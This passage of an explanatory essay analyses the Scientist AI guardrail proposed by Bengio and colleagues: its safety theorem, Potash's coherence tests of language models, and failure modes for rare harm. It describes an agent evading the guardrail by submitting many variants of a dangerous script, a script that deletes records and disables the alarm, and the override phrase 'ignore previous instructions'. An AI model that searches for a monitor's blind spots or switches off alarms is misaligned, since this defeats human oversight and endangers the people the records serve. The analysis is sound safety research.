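For example, if R were 10⁻¹² and C were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once we accept that C is finite. The safety case therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can currently compute either.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before a chatbot causes widespread psychological harm. If 1% of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The assumption matters because a single tendency to underestimate psychological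 harm could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of Predictors had that tendency, R would be about 1%.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions based on what happened after deployment. Training therefore doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors, although it could still favour them by accident. This argument is more convincing, but the paper explicitly leaves out harm from ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Such mistakes could also cause a hospital to lose its records.

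A simpler result is that a Predictor close enough to the exact posterior is as safe as the posterior itself. This holds only if the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, which checking each action separately doesn't guarantee. If 100 actions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 nats, each one passes a threshold of 0.1, but together they could raise the log-odds by 5 nats, which would turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.5%.

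Other parts of the design are only requirements so far, and the paper contains no experiments. It states what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It requires a training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes but does not choose one. It also assumes that the Predictor will learn what factual statements mean in areas where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that the truth of a claim often explains many sources at once, so a good model of the data should represent that truth.

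### Do separate answers fit together?

Direct answers avoid sampling, but nothing forces a network's answers to different questions to come from a single joint distribution. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven current language models. In one item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reader has to judge from past reports whether one newspaper is careful. The exact probabilities satisfy

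0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 and 0.374 are the probabilities of closure if it is and isn't, and 0.307 is the overall probability of closure. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and measured the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the one implied by the others.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persisted under rewording |
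|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The last column estimates the inconsistency that remains after removing the effect of wording. It can exceed the average because it comes from a smaller set of questions and gives large gaps more weight. The sample is small, so only the values for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above zero.

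The best models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. On the hardest items, which described the evidence only in words and combined several claims, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Gaps that large could easily change a guardrail's decision at a threshold of 0.5. But Potash used only questions whose overall answer had a true probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the test doesn't show how coherent these models are about rare harm.

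Potash also included questions about imposed actions, based on tables of battery tests. The models nearly always answered correctly, but on one table DeepSeek gave 67% instead of 60.5% as the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging. The 67% was the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. GLM made the same kind of mistake on that table.

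Splitting a question into parts, as the Explainer does, didn't generally make the answers more accurate. The combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. These models weren't trained for coherence, so the results are a baseline for Scientist AI, not a test of it. Direct answers that differed from the combined answer by more than 0.5 had two to five times the error of those that differed by less than 0.1, so a guardrail could refuse to approve an action when its two answers disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence for approving the action, since a model that gave every harm a probability of zero would be perfectly coherent.

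Longer reasoning didn't make the models in Potash's test more coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning and found that those without it violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning removed most of the discrepancy, and letting the models run code extended this improvement to posteriors with no exact formula. This is compatible with Potash's result, because some reasoning can help a lot even if more of it doesn't.

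### Rare harm and missing hazards

A Predictor can be very accurate by ordinary standards and still fail as a guardrail. The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper assumes that the difference between Q and the exact posterior shrinks towards zero for nearly all questions. If a difference of 0.001 is allowed, the Predictor could give a probability of 1 in 10,000 both with and without the script, and the guardrail would detect no rise. Training may do little to correct this, because under the usual log loss, predicting 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 3 in 10,000 adds an average penalty of only 0.00013 nats. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight, which helps, but a loss that compared log-odds would penalise the error far more.

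They respond to the general worry about approximation by proposing cautious thresholds and abstention when uncertainty is large. They accept that the exact posterior is usually intractable, as the hardness results for conditioning would suggest, and that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. In the 2024 paper, they hope that amortised methods such as GFlowNets will make the approximation good enough. A cautious threshold works only if the Predictor can detect its own uncertainty, and a confident but wrong answer of 1 in 10,000 would not trigger abstention.

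The exceptions allowed by "nearly all questions" also matter, because an agent can look for them. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the harm of one dangerous script in 1,000. An agent that submits 1,000 different versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. The 2026 paper excludes deliberate attacks from its guarantees, but suggests that contextualization would offer some protection, because the system would treat a hidden instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" as something a source wrote, not as a command.

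Even the exact posterior can miss a hazard if the data contain no evidence of it. If the backup system has an unrecorded fault, the posterior may reasonably give the script a low probability of harm. The 2026 guarantees compare the Predictor with the posterior, not with reality, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

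The records of harm can also mislead. Under one theory, H might mean that patient records were lost, and under another, that an alarm reported the loss. As long as the alarm works, both theories fit the data equally well. A script that deletes the patient records and switches off the alarm causes harm under the first theory but not under the second. The 2024 paper points out that a small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set until the first failure, so the worst-theory bound would block the script. A posterior average would also block it if both theories had substantial weight, but not if the prior strongly favoured the second.

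A related objection is that the network might represent a hazard internally without reporting it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its reasons in words, and that training penalises reasons whose probabilities don't fit the conclusion. They acknowledge that this doesn't address knowledge the network can't express in words.

The 2026 design does not start from a pretrained language model, although the paper describing it says that fine-tuning one could provide early evidence about the approach. In July, LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies'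 AI systems.
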